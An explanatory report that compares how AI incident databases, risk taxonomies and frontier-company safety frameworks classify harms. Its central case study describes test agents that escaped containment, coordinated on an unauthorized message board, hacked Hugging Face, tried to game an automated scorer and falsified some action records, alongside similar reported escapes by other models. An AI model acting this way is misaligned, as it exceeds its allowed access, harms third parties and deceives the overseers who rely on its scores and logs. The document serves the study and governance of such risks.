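The AI Incident Database accepts public reports, which its editors review. An alleged harm or near harm is enough for an entry, without proof. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the database hosts several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and that nobody has applied any of them to every incident. One comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues review the result. This process had covered few cases by 2024, when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* counted 214 incidents with CSET labels.

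The OECD's monitor relies on software instead, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each article as an incident, a hazard or neither, and the most common label becomes the event's label. Another model uses the leading articles to fill in details such as the type of harm. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event.

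The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database, 1,600 so far according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and uses a language model to classify them. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first sorts the reported harms into ten categories, then rates the severity of each harm separately from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). When rating severity, it doesn't see the commentary in the original reports, which had contributed to mistakes.

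All three records depend on someone noticing and reporting an event. The benefits agency that slowly loses its trained caseworkers would probably not appear in any of them until a scandal made the news, and the entry would then describe the scandal rather than the gradual loss of staff.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Perset and Aranda classify actual harm, in order of severity, as an incident, a serious incident or a disaster. They use two other terms for harm that has not happened. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and a serious AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident, such as a death, or to a disaster.

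The OECD definitions count near misses as hazards. If a chatbot gives a man working instructions for making a poison and the police arrest him before he buys the ingredients, the event can be recorded as a serious hazard because it could plausibly have led to deaths. The definitions also cover harm that occurs during a system's development and harm from interactions between several agents.

Even a change inside a company can enter the record. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD monitor, covers OpenAI's decision to dissolve the team that monitored catastrophic risks. The software included it on the grounds that losing dedicated oversight plausibly makes future incidents more likely.

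The weak point is the word "plausibly", which sets no minimum probability. A coder who thinks any escape from a test could end in disaster would label every escape a serious hazard, while a more sceptical coder would label none. Coders also have few events to work with, because companies seldom have to publish events that hurt nobody. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

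### How far coders agree

If two people put the same event in different categories, a count of events by category depends partly on who did the coding. The percentage of cases they agree on is a misleading check because some agreement occurs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

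Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 incidents involved physical harm. Each answers yes for 20 incidents, and they agree on 84 of the 100. They would be expected to agree on 68 per cent by chance alone (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, well below the raw agreement of 0.84.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports on 1,331 incidents involving children, 150 of which were classified by more than one coder. Before the coders discussed their differences, their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed and on flags for worst cases. Existing taxonomies already include the type of harm, while the other two fields are closer to cause and severity.

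Software has similar trouble rating severity. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20 per cent of the tracker's severity ratings differed from a person's by one or two points, and some differed by much more. Two points separate the middle of a five-point scale from "catastrophic". The MIT AI Risk Initiative says it has not yet completed a systematic validation study and that users should treat the patterns as indicative. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that, on some questions about vehicle injuries and chatbots, a language model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But it tested one model in a single run, on fairly familiar kinds of harm.

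### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access.

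From 8 July, some agents bypassed the restrictions and found login details that users of Hugging Face and other services had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day, and began to contain it. It reports no effect on its customers' data.

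Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, examined the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to produce information for the group.

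The investigators inferred motives from the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and these agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Earlier reports had described a simpler motive. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were looking for answers to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

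At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified steps, all on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. But OpenAI's testers used the scorer to learn what the models could do, so the falsified steps come close to meeting the definition of a deceptive agent as one that misleads its testers.

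These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They were not paid, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts. Their remit did not cover the events during training that preceded the attack, so they could not establish whether training had encouraged this behaviour. The agents' written reasoning may also not fully explain why they acted, though they apparently did not try to disguise it.

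### Warnings and similar cases

OpenAI's report describes earlier events that could have gone into a register of near misses. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet and failed. Later that month other agents built a message board and reached the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an evaluation, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. It did not publicly describe the agents' months of coordination until August.

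At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed similar cases, dating back to April, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems, according to a Reuters story that CTech carried. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for some of them. In one, a research model that could not reach its fictional target reportedly scanned about 9,000 real ones and broke into a company's application, then stopped after recognising that the system was real. In another, a software package reportedly ran on 15 real systems.

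The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported unwanted hacking in its tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation* includes an article about this.

Two companies thus had agents escape from tests in the same spring. If each had noticed its first case and reported it to a shared register, the other could have checked its own test systems months before the attack on Hugging Face. A harm taxonomy would not have prompted either report, because an escape that injures nobody fits none of its categories. It also would not distinguish the research model that stopped from the agents that carried on, a difference that matters greatly for assessing loss of control.

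### How the records classified the break-in

The AI Incident Database has one entry for the attack on Hugging Face, with 12 reports and a single named editor. The entry lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties, and the editor's notes cover events up to September. In late November 2026 it had no label from any harm taxonomy. A reader can learn a good deal about the attack from the entry, but someone counting incidents by type of harm would miss it.

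The OECD monitor has at least ten entries on the break-in, dated 21 July to 6 September. The software labelled the first, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an incident, on the grounds that the agents had disrupted critical infrastructure. Ten days later it labelled *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) a hazard. The stated reason was that no direct harm had occurred yet, but the summary mentions breaches at Hugging Face and another company. Both entries list economic or property harm and reputational harm, so the harm-type fields do not show whether harm has occurred or is only possible.

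Other entries added new types of harm. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) includes harm to human or fundamental rights. *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), about OpenAI's later pause in development, lists only "Other". The software labeled *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) as harm to a community as well as to property, because agents had also flooded a German programming site with more than 18,000 messages.

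The four-day limit probably explains much of the repetition, since news about the attack continued for weeks. Someone tallying entries would count the one attack ten or more times, and might conclude that such events were becoming common.

The MIT tracker's ten harm categories include damage to infrastructure, damage to property and privacy infringement, any of which could apply to the attack. None covers an AI system acting without authorization. The tracker's severity scale rates the harm that an incident caused, so the attack would probably score low.

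California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report certain "critical safety incidents". As Sidhu and colleagues explain, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which excludes the attack on Hugging Face. Deception can count before anyone is harmed, but only if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception, but lawyers could still argue about whether tricking an automated scorer undermines monitoring and whether the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

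### The break-in under the five harm themes

A coder using the themes of Shelby and colleagues could make these entries:

| Theme | Possible entry for the break-in |
|---|---|
| Representational harms | None |
| Allocative harms | Hugging Face's costs, as economic loss, though the theme is mainly about marginalised groups |
| Quality-of-service harms | None, since no group received a worse service than another |
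| Interpersonal harms | Use of people's exposed login details, as a privacy violation |
| Social-system harms | Damage to trust in a platform that many developers share, if anyone can show it |

The attack can be classified, but the entries would be the same if a human intruder had used the same login details and copied the same code. They don't record that hundreds of agents worked together or that their developer failed to notice for days. They also make the event look minor. The actual damage was fairly minor, and a coder who exaggerated it to make the entry look important would mislead everyone who used the record.

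A better record would link an incident entry, for the damage to Hugging Face, to a serious hazard entry, for what similar agents might do with more dangerous access. The OECD's definitions allow this, because the same event can cause one harm and plausibly lead to another, but the monitor gives each event a single label. The hazard entry should state its evidence and the likely causes, such as impossible tasks, weak isolation and an alarm that nobody acted on. News reports rarely contain enough detail for that. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and information about an agent's tools for investigators, and the inquiry at OpenAI depended on such logs.

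### Whether these risks are still speculative

In 2026, hundreds of AI agents secretly coordinated an attack, a scenario that a critic could reasonably have called speculation before then. The agents acted outside their limits, organised themselves and falsified some records, and OpenAI did not detect the attack until it was over. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot".

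OpenAI traced and contained the activity, so the attack did not meet the definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A sceptic can also argue that this was a failure of ordinary computer security, since OpenAI had switched safeguards off and set tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, but checking its report was outside the investigators' remit.

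The sceptic is right that people can correct these causes, but the recovery is less reassuring than it seems. By the morning of 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity fell sharply. OpenAI noticed a week later. The attack therefore ended more because of the length of the test than because anyone intervened, so it provides little evidence about how quickly people would have stopped agents that kept running.

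Permanent loss of control remains a prediction, but that prediction now rests partly on observed behaviour. The attack provides much less evidence about mass-casualty misuse, because no person asked for it and it had nothing to do with weapons. The attack also does not show how far the agents would have gone for a better score. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations of such incidents to examine whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe under different circumstances.

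## The MIT AI Risk Repository as a single scheme

The incident records had no harm category for AI agents that act together without authorization. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs one of those records, also maintains the AI Risk Repository, which does cover them. The repository is a public database of risks that researchers copied from other taxonomies, with two schemes for classifying them. Its sources include both the five harm themes and papers on extreme risks from advanced AI, so it is a practical test of whether one scheme can cover both.

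Slattery, Saeri and colleagues explain how they built the repository in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024, updated 2025). They define an AI risk as any unfortunate event that could come about through building or deploying AI. The definition does not mention severity, but it covers dangers that arise before release and does not require that anyone has suffered, so it includes cases where testers catch an agent deceiving them. Only eight of the 65 source documents in the 2025 edition defined risk, and their definitions differed.

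### Fitting many taxonomies into one

In April 2024 the researchers searched for documents that mentioned AI, one of the words "risk", "harm" or "hazard", and a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework". This search could find writing on weapons and control that the review behind the five themes was likely to miss, because that review searched for eight phrases about harm. The researchers kept 43 of 17,288 documents, and experts' recommendations later raised the total to 65. They recorded each category and subcategory of risk in these documents as a separate entry in its original wording, which gave 1,612 entries.

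To sort the entries, they used a method called best-fit framework synthesis, which has five steps:

1. Choose the published taxonomy that suits the purpose best.
2. Try to put every entry into one of its categories.
3. Collect the entries that fit nowhere and look for themes among them.
4. Reword the categories, add new ones or change the structure.
5. Sort the entries again with the revised version, and repeat until every relevant entry fits.

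They started with *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and others, because it was widely cited and unusually comprehensive. It has six areas:

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | A model works badly in languages that were rare in its training data |
| Information hazards | A model reveals private details about someone |
| Misinformation harms | A user acts on false legal advice |
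| Malicious uses | A criminal uses a model to write harmful software |
| Human-computer interaction harms | A user trusts a humanlike chatbot too much and tells it secrets |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Training a model causes carbon emissions, or automation destroys jobs |

Suppose the database contained only five entries: a chatbot repeats an ethnic stereotype, a criminal uses a model to attack a bank's computers, an attacker corrupts a model's training data, rival companies skip safety tests to release first, and an AI system resists shutdown. The stereotype belongs in the first area and the attack on the bank belongs under malicious uses. The other three have no obvious place, so coders would need new categories for them.

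Starting from an existing taxonomy is faster than building a new one, but as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, the first taxonomy then shapes how researchers see all the others.

### What did not fit

The real leftovers resembled those in the example. The most common were failures and limitations of AI systems (including safety problems), attacks on their security, and competitive pressure or other governance failures. The researchers grouped security with privacy, added competition and governance failure to the socioeconomic area, and created a seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", for the failures of AI systems.

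Mass-casualty misuse was not among the common leftovers because Weidinger's taxonomy already had an area for malicious uses. It had no area for deceptive agents or systems that escape control, so these went into the new domain. A conventional taxonomy therefore needs much less change to cover misuse than to cover the other two catastrophic cases, provided that it already has a category for people who use AI to do harm.

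The five themes have no category of that kind for weapons. The coders matched the taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues to ten of the finished scheme's 24 subdomains, but not to weapons and mass harm or to any subdomain in the seventh domain. If they had started from the five themes, weapons would probably have been left over too. They matched *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and others, to only two subdomains, one for weapons and mass harm and the other for dangerous capabilities. The two documents have no subdomain in common. A company that used only one of them would miss everything in the other, which is the best argument for an integrated scheme.

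The seventh domain covers more than catastrophic risks. Its largest subdomain, lack of capability or robustness, includes software that fails on unusual data and accounts for 9 per cent of all the risks in the 2025 edition. The domain also includes opaque decisions and the welfare of AI systems that might one day have feelings. Someone who read that 26 per cent of published risks concern "AI system safety" could therefore easily overestimate how much has been written about loss of control.

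The good fit also proves little about the categories, because the researchers kept revising them until the relevant entries fitted. They still left out about 13 per cent of the entries, mostly because those entries lacked detail or did not describe a risk. The journal version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), gives "damage to political and economic institutions" as an example of a description too broad to code by cause. A writer mentioning gradual loss of control in passing might use much the same words.

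### A separate taxonomy of causes

Some published categories describe how a danger arises without specifying a harm. "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" could cover a biased hiring model or a runaway agent. Other categories, such as "noisy training data", are much narrower. The two kinds could not fit into one list, so the repository has a second taxonomy for causes, applied to the same entries.

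They used the same method, starting with Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Yampolskiy combines two stages at which a system can become dangerous with four reasons, which gives eight pathways:

| Stage | On purpose | By mistake | Because of the environment | By itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A | C | E | G |
| After deployment | B | D | F | H |

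Using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under pathway B, while a released system that improves itself until nobody can control it falls under pathway H.

The coders found "cause" too vague when they tried to apply it, so they replaced it with the actor responsible. After three rounds of changes, the causal taxonomy had three parts, each with an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases:

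- Entity: whether the source attributes the risk to a human or to an AI system.
- Intent: whether the outcome was expected or unexpected when the entity pursued its goal.
- Timing: whether the risk arises before or after deployment, meaning use by people other than the developers.

In the MIT AI Risk Repository, an AI system can count as acting intentionally. In their first working version, the researchers classed a danger that a system produced by itself as unintentional. In the final version, an agent that misleads testers to pass a test acts intentionally, because misleading them is an expected result of pursuing its goal. The label does not imply that the agent is conscious. Coders labelled 49 per cent of the entries about AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones as both caused by AI and intentional.

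The entity label is less reliable than it looks, because coders followed the wording of the sources. If a writer said that "the model generates" stereotypes, coders attributed the risk to the AI system, even if the writer held the people who chose the training data responsible. Coders attributed 70 per cent of the entries on unfair discrimination to AI. Slattery and colleagues concede that many risks presented as being about AI can be reduced only if people act differently.

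### How often catastrophic risks appear

The 2025 edition gives the share of all risks that fall in each subdomain and the share of documents that mention it. These are the subdomains closest to the three catastrophic cases, with unfair discrimination for comparison:

| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 5% | 57% |
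| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | 33% |
| 7.1 AI with goals that conflict with human ones | 7% | 48% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 25% |

Writers on AI risk thus mention weapons and mass harm almost as widely as discrimination. Subdomains 4.2, 7.1 and 7.2 together contain about 16 per cent of the risks, slightly more than the whole domain of discrimination and toxicity. But the average document covered only eight of the 24 subdomains. In the detailed coding, the catalogue of risk sources by Gipiškis and colleagues covered the most, with 19.

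Slattery and colleagues raised the totals in March 2026 to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The documents still covered an average of eight subdomains each, but the most covered by any one document had risen to 20. Multi-agent risks appeared in 7 per cent of the documents, up from 5 per cent. In both editions the sources placed only 13 per cent of risks before deployment, and Slattery and colleagues warn in the 2026 article that this imbalance may hide threats from development. Four months after the update, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

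Researchers have also applied the taxonomies to more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). If the categories don't distinguish between two dangers, a survey that uses them to classify what governments regulate may not distinguish between them either.

### Why frequency is not importance

Each percentage in the repository is a share of entries, so a document that divides a subject finely affects the percentages more than one that does not. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first release had about 770 risks from 43 documents, or about 18 per document, while the third added about 600 risks from only nine documents, or about 67 per document. A few long lists can therefore change the percentages considerably.

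Multi-agent risks, for example, made up 3 per cent of all the risks in the 2025 edition, although only three documents covered them. One of the three was a report devoted entirely to the subject. Unfair discrimination made up twice that share, but 63 per cent of the documents covered it.

Counting documents avoids this problem, but the documents are not independent. The set includes three papers by Weidinger and others, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the first two cover the same 13 subdomains. One research group's view of AI risk therefore counts more than once, and the same group supplied the starting taxonomy.

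Even a perfect count of independent opinions would measure how much attention a subject gets, which depends on funding, fashion and how easy the subject is to study. The counts could help identify neglected subjects, but the figures of 7 per cent for AI systems pursuing their own goals and 6 per cent for discrimination give no reason to spend more on the first than the second. Slattery and colleagues present the repository as a catalogue, not as an argument that some risks matter more than others.

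### The three cases under the four tests

The table applies the four tests to an engineered-pathogen attack, a deceptive agent and the two forms of loss of control. Each placement follows the most natural reading of the definitions, but a coder could defend others.

| Case | Place | Distinction | Gravity | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen attack | 4.2 | Separate from faulty software, but together with ordinary malware | Not recorded | Human, intentional, after deployment |
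| Deceptive agent found in testing | 7.1 or 7.2 | Separate from deliberate misuse and simple error | Not recorded | AI, intentional, before deployment |
| Sudden loss of control | 7.1 | Together with minor conflicts between a system and its user | Not recorded | AI, often intentional, at various stages |
| Gradual loss of control | 5.2 | Together with personal overdependence on AI | Not recorded | Often "other" |

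The repository has a category for every case, including the deceptive agent. It also had one for the Hugging Face attack before the attack happened. The 2025 edition describes collusion, in which AI agents cooperate in undesired ways and get around safeguards, as one of three kinds of multi-agent failure, based on a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and others. Including anticipated risks can therefore give a taxonomy useful categories before an incident makes them necessary.

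The scheme distinguishes cases less well. No subdomain is called "loss of control". Sudden loss of control belongs mainly with AI systems that pursue their own goals, though some of the sources suggest that dangerous capabilities alone might be enough to cause it. Gradual loss of control belongs in 5.2, which covers delegating key decisions to AI. The 2025 edition's description of 5.2 includes both people who rely on AI to decide what to eat and organisations that hand over control to stay competitive. The benefits agency that could no longer carry out an elected government's reform would therefore be in the same subdomain as those people.

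The causal labels can roughly guide a regulator. The pathogen attack is labelled human, intentional and post-deployment, so controls on who can use a model are more relevant than better testing for accidental faults. But this combination is the most common of the 27 possible, covering 18 per cent of all risks, and it would also apply to a student who uses AI to cheat on an essay. The deceptive agent's entity label is only "AI", so a developer would not know from it to look for the impossible tasks and weak isolation that contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

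For gradual loss of control, coders chose "other" for both entity and intent in 32 per cent of the entries in 5.2, more than any other combination. This coding is accurate if many people and systems contribute to the loss of control without a common plan, but it doesn't give anyone information they can act on.

### One danger in two subdomains

Subdomain 4.2 covers people who use AI to develop weapons or attack computers. Subdomain 7.2 covers AI systems with capabilities that could cause mass harm, including weapons development and hacking. The difference is roughly between an event and a hazard. A model that can help design a pathogen belongs in 7.2 even if nobody misuses it, and an attacker's use of it to make the pathogen belongs in 4.2. But the definition of 7.2 also covers mass harm by malicious people, so the boundary depends on whether a writer emphasises the capability or its misuse.

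Coders did treat the two differently:

| | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 7.2 Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to humans | 76% | 7% |
| Attributed to AI | 15% | 91% |
| Intentional | 85% | 69% |
| After deployment | 88% | 44% |

The division between humans and AI is clear, but it may partly reflect how each risk is worded. "Terrorists could use a model to design a pathogen" suggests 4.2 and a human cause, while "A model could give terrorists the design of a pathogen" suggests 7.2 and an AI cause. Both sentences describe the same danger, and the best countermeasures are the same.

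The researchers accept that a risk can belong to several domains, but assign each entry to the most relevant subdomain. A reader studying AI-assisted weapons who opens only 4.2 would therefore miss the weapons entries in 7.2. Each choice also affects the percentages, because moving an entry from 7.2 to 4.2 lowers one share and raises the other.

The attack on Hugging Face would be even harder to assign. The agents cooperated (7.6), acted against their developer's limits (7.1) and could break into computers (7.2). If a coder chose 7.1, a later researcher counting multi-agent events would miss the largest known example. Tagging an entry with every category that applies, as Wang and colleagues first did with harms to disabled people, would avoid this. The category shares would then add up to more than 100 per cent, but this is a minor drawback.

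It is also uncertain whether other people would make the same choices. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), one person has extracted and coded the new entries since the second release, taking unclear cases to the team. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users can categorise new risks reliably. Two of the researchers agreed on 21 of 23 records in a trial, but they were deciding which documents to include, which is easier than judging whether a sentence about pathogens describes a misuse or a capability.

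### Severity in a different dataset

The repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is, how risks interact, or what type of damage they cause, such as deaths or lost money. The name of subdomain 4.2 includes "mass harm", and the definition of 7.2 requires a potential for it, but entries in 4.2 are not necessarily grave. The subdomain also covers cheaper malware, which might make a small firm lose a day's work. An entry for such malware would not show how severe, widespread or irreversible the harm is.

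Severity fields would often have been hard to fill from the sources. A published category such as "privacy risks" has no definite number of victims, so a coder would have to invent one. Leaving severity out is therefore defensible in a catalogue of what others have written, though it makes the catalogue a poor basis for setting priorities.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative addresses severity in separate projects, including a survey that asks experts which AI risks they expect to cause the most severe harms and an incident tracker with a five-point severity scale. A prototype called the AI Risk Navigator links these datasets to the repository. Users can therefore match a type of risk with a judgement of its severity, but only as precisely as the categories allow. A single rating for all of subdomain 4.2 would apply equally to a pandemic and to an attack on one company's website.

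Interactions between risks are harder to add. Competitive pressure (6.4) can lead a company to release a system before testing whether it deceives people (7.1), and poor regulation (6.5) can leave nobody with the authority to stop the release. The repository contains all three risks but does not connect them. Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which ordinary social harms combine into a collapse, would appear as unrelated entries.

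### Seven domains or three groups

The *International AI Safety Report* has a much simpler scheme. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary, the 2024 interim edition sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risk, and added a set of factors that make several risks worse. The 2026 edition also has a class of systemic risks.

The three groups differ in how harm comes about. In malicious use, a person wants to do harm. In a malfunction, a system does something its developers and users did not want. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI and can arise even if every system works as intended. On this reading, the pathogen attack is malicious use, the deceptive agent is a malfunction, and gradual loss of control is systemic. Each group suggests a different kind of remedy: respectively, restrictions on users, better engineering and testing,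 and changes to institutions.

A coder could learn this scheme in minutes, and it avoids the problem with subdomains 4.2 and 7.2 because it has no separate group for a model's capabilities. But testers who find a dangerous capability before anyone misuses it have to guess which group it will end up in. For example, if a model can find flaws in power company software, a criminal might exploit that ability, or an agent might use it without permission.

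The groups are also very broad. "Malfunctions" would include both a rogue agent and a speech recogniser that mishears some accents, though the repository puts them in different domains. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, uses four types: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. These would separate the rogue agent from the speech recogniser, but gradual loss of control fits both loss of control and systemic risks, so a coder would again have to choose between two categories for one danger.

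## Two risk classifications inside frontier AI companies

The MIT repository puts weapons and discrimination in one scheme, but the companies that build the most capable models mostly cover them in separate documents. One set of documents governs what customers may do with a model and how the model should respond, with rules sorted by kind of harm, such as fraud or election interference. The other is a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes how the company will respond when a model crosses one. A finding about fraud usually leads to refusals or closed accounts, whereas a finding about biological weapons can delay a release.

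### Rules sorted by harm

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, customers may not use Anthropic's Claude models to run fake accounts, suppress voter turnout, track people without their consent or arm drones. When Claude contributes to decisions about health, money, legal rights or livelihoods, a qualified person must oversee those decisions and the people affected must know that AI was involved. Customers who connect Claude to dangerous machinery must be able to stop it, and the machinery must stay safe if Claude disconnects.

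These rules bind customers, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave whoever is using them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency, and conceded that current models do not yet fully reflect them. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI groups the bans into dangerous or illegal activity, security breaches, deception, and sexual, violent or hateful content.

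### Thresholds sorted by capability

The frameworks bind the developer instead. The table compares the three companies' frameworks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025 (OpenAI began a rewrite in August 2026) | July 2026 | September 2025 |
| Risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment, more tentatively |
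| Harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Severe harm, with no fixed figure |
| Response to a crossing | Safeguards before release, and at the top level during development too | Stronger safeguards and a published analysis of the remaining risk | Review of the argument for safety before release |
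| Who decides | Company leaders, with an advisory group and a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger a capability poses must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

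Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as science undergraduates, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon whose consequences could match those of COVID-19.

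The third threshold concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A model crosses it if people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with evidence about its own safety. The threshold therefore covers the deceptive agent that no harm list could classify.

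The fourth threshold is automated research. AI crosses it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or by doubling the pace of progress. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, models advance by a factor of nine. At double the pace, they would advance by a factor of 81 in a year, because the gains multiply.

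None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers a model's ability to help people carry out cyberattacks, which OpenAI does track. Anthropic's customers may still face rules and filters against hacking. Both companies are concerned with catastrophe, but they disagree about which risks to include.

The two systems also depend on each other, because a finding about a model's capabilities can trigger safeguards that include rules about harmful requests. At the first weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what a model will say or quickly detect people who break the usage policy. At the fourth, it recommends an internal usage policy that even the chief executive could not bypass.

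### When a model crosses a threshold

Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the May 2025 version, it could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after adding the required safeguards. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

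Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated research threshold. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise covers a model that passes only a weapons threshold, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

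The reasoning about competitors is serious, but the change replaced a condition that outsiders could check with one that depends on Anthropic's view of its rivals. Anthropic partly compensates by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight of the company, to approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors. It publishes risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues claim by claim that harm from misaligned models is unlikely, and lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

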